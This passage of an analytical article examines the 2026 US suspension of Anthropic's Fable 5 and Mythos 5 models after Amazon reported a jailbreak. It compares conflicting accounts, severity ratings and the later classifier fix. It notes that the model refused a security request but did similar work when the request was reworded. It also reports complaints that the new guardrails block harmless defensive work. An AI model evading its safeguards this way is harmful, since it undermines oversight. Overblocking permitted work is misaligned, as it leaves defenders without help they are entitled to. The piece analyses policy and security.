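Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with officials about something else. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3* collects two other accounts. In the Financial Times's account, Jassy spoke to officials on 12 June and raised only general concerns about frontier models. In WIRED's, a White House official says that Jassy phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent specifically about Fable 5. It's also unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own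 initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

### The government's reasons

The directive required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government apparently wanted this result. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order meant the model couldn't stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to people familiar with the call quoted by the Wall Street Journal.

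Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter did give two legal grounds. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

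The administration's fullest public explanation came the next day from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) quotes him as saying a "highly credible trusted partner" had broken Fable 5's guardrails, the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and "Dario refused". According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

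Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to resolve the matter. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's first position was "this is not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic says it never refused. Both may be true, since Anthropic could deny that there was much to fix and still be willing to talk.

Accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes' warning, with no earlier mention of a national security threat. The 90 minutes could have been the final deadline after a day of talks, but that wouldn't explain the source's claim that the company hadn't heard of the threat earlier.

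Another reported reason for the suspension, suspected Chinese use of the jailbreak, has little support. Semafor reported the suspicion but could not establish its basis, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company. Mowshowitz cites a later report in The Verge that traced the story to confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

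### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's main defence was that less capable models could produce the results Amazon had obtained. Anthropic tested such models on the same code, and many, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the single exploit.

These tests are good evidence about the material in Amazon's report, although Anthropic ran them itself and had a great deal of money at stake. They are much weaker evidence about what the technique can do, because flaws that Haiku 4.5 can exploit are too easy to show whether the technique also gives access to the abilities that set Fable 5 apart. Someone who used it on harder code might have got more help from Fable 5.

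That possibility is the best argument for the government. Mowshowitz states it with the image of a bear that has left its cage and so far eaten only two flowers: the worrying part is the open cage. He doesn't accept the argument in this case, because he thinks Fable 5 worked as intended, but he proposes an experiment that would test it:

1. Take valuable, unrepaired software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
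2. Ask people who don't know where the flaw is to attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique.
3. Compare their results with those of people who use the two weaker models.

If the Fable 5 group did clearly better, the government would have been right to worry. Neither Anthropic's published tests nor the public statements by Sacks and Lutnick include this comparison.

### The outside experts and the replies to them

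Anthropic called the finding a minor bypass of a cautious safeguard. Moussouris said it wasn't a bypass at all, since defenders have to be able to ask a model to repair code and test the repair. Anthropic's description fits the facts better, because Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it. The safeguard failed to do what Anthropic built it to do, even if the work was harmless.

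Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter had more than 40 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos says that Amazon's findings don't appear unique to Anthropic's models, and that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". He had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute. The other signatories mostly had less information, since by Moussouris's account her colleagues hadn't read the paper. Their signatures show how much defenders wanted the model back, but are weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

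The letter also says that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic, however, says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Officials who had heard Anthropic describe Mythos as exceptionally dangerous had some reason to be alarmed when a major cloud company told them that the public version's safeguards had failed.

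The administration's reported reply to Moussouris didn't address her technical argument. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". Kahn adds that the same source faulted Anthropic because Chris Krebs had vouched for her analysis. Trump had fired Krebs as head of the federal cybersecurity agency in his first term. In a post that Reece (2026) quotes, Sacks made a better argument, that a company known for caution should have been willing to meet a "reasonable safety request".

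### From the report to the rating

If Fortune's account is right, Amazon told the developer promptly, as a finder should. But the White House then learned of the finding through phone calls between executives and officials who weren't security specialists. An executive order of 2 June had called for a government clearinghouse for such flaws, but it wasn't running yet. There was also no agreed written form for the government to report a jailbreak to a developer. On 12 June Anthropic was still guessing what the directive was based on, and referred to a report "that we believe" was the basis.

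The two sides therefore hadn't confirmed the attack together before the government acted. Anthropic had reviewed what it thought was the right document. The government's tests aren't public. On 18 June, four members of Congress requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other available models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Engineers from Amazon, Anthropic and the government could have settled the basic facts in a day by running the technique together on the same code.

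Neither industry severity scale existed yet. The table below gives illustrative scores for both accounts under the Frontier Model Forum's later framework. The government's account is scored on the assumption that the technique gave access to the unprotected model's abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks.

| Component, 0 to 3 | If Anthropic is right | If the government is right |
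|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models give the same results | 3, because the model is as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Breadth | 1, for one kind of routine task | 2, for many targets but related kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | 1, because people have to do several steps by hand | 2, because the model writes the attack code |
| Ease of discovery | 2, because researchers found it within days | 2, for the same reason |
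| Result | Zero, because there is no capability gain | 9 of 12 |

Nearly all of the dispute is therefore about capability gain. Anthropic's own draft scale gives a similar split. On the company's account, the assessor stops at the first component and records CJS-0. On the government's account, the jailbreak gets the full 4 points for capability gain but none for ease of discovery while Amazon keeps it private. The ease-of-discovery score, and with it the jailbreak's severity on the government's account, would have risen on 15 June, when Moussouris described the technique on her company's website in defence of Anthropic.

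The public evidence favours Anthropic's assessment. A cautious assessor on 12 June could still have recorded a provisional rating well above zero, because nobody had tried the technique on harder targets.

### Who was in charge, and what they chose

Amodei negotiated with several senior government officials, including Lutnick and Bessent. He had the authority to withdraw the model, but he was also defending the launch of his company's most important product. No one in the government was visibly in charge of the decision, and the four members of Congress had to ask who in the administration could restore access. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

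Anthropic had milder options than removing the model, although Sacks describes removal as the only alternative to fixing the jailbreak. While engineers ran further tests, it could have widened what its classifiers blocked for a few days or sent all security-related coding requests to Opus 4.8. Either would have annoyed programmers, but far fewer people would have lost their work than in a worldwide shutdown.

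The directive was also broader than the reported problem. It covered Mythos 5, although a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave the trusted partners who used Mythos 5 nothing new. Mowshowitz points out that excluding Mythos 5 would at least have let their defensive work continue.

He also thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, however weak their case, and argued afterwards. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that each day offline costs the same amount and that Anthropic could have offered a two-day pause for testing. The shutdown lasted about 19 days, so the offer would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the shutdown by more than

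$$\frac{2}{19} \approx 11\%$$

This relies on hindsight and assumes that officials would have let the model return after two days. Anthropic also worried about the precedent. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. A voluntary pause with a fixed end date would have set a much weaker precedent.

### The repair

The classifier that Anthropic trained while Fable 5 was offline blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company doesn't say how often the classifier blocks variations written to evade it, which would be the more useful figure.

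The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no rate, so outsiders can't weigh the extra blocking against the benefit. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about the fix, at least for the exact technique, but right that it would make the model worse for defenders. In July she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

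The new classifier may bring little benefit. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit, so an attacker who wanted only that material could still get it. The classifier protects the public mainly if the technique would have worked on harder targets, which Anthropic considers a remote possibility.

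The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's specialists thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as broken, though they may still have wanted this particular gap closed.

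### Lifting the controls

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. In a letter on 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but didn't mention Fable 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that his letter, which Reuters saw, also referred to promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. The government hadn't announced beforehand what evidence would end the suspension, so it's impossible to tell whether the classifier,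 the CAISI tests or the promises ended it. It's also unclear what changed between 26 and 30 June.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was to return later to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

Along with the severity scale and a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

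- **Early access.** Government evaluators will get models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and the safeguards that go with them, before a broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- **Faster warnings.** Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and give them its new safeguards to test. It will also take part in the clearinghouse.
- **Joint research.** The company will set up teams for shared priorities and supply computing power.
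- **A common standard.** It will help develop voluntary security and evaluation rules for all frontier developers.

The second commitment would have helped most in June, because officials would have heard about Amazon's finding from Anthropic, with an assessment attached. But its only deadline is "quickly", and it applies only to jailbreaks that Anthropic considers significant. Anthropic probably would not have considered Amazon's finding significant.

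The withdrawal letter ended the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it didn't settle whether the department could impose the same requirement on another developer. Mayer Brown says the directive was a first if the controlled item was the model itself, and not its weights or source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. The directive depended on a power over remote access that a bill before Congress would grant. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.
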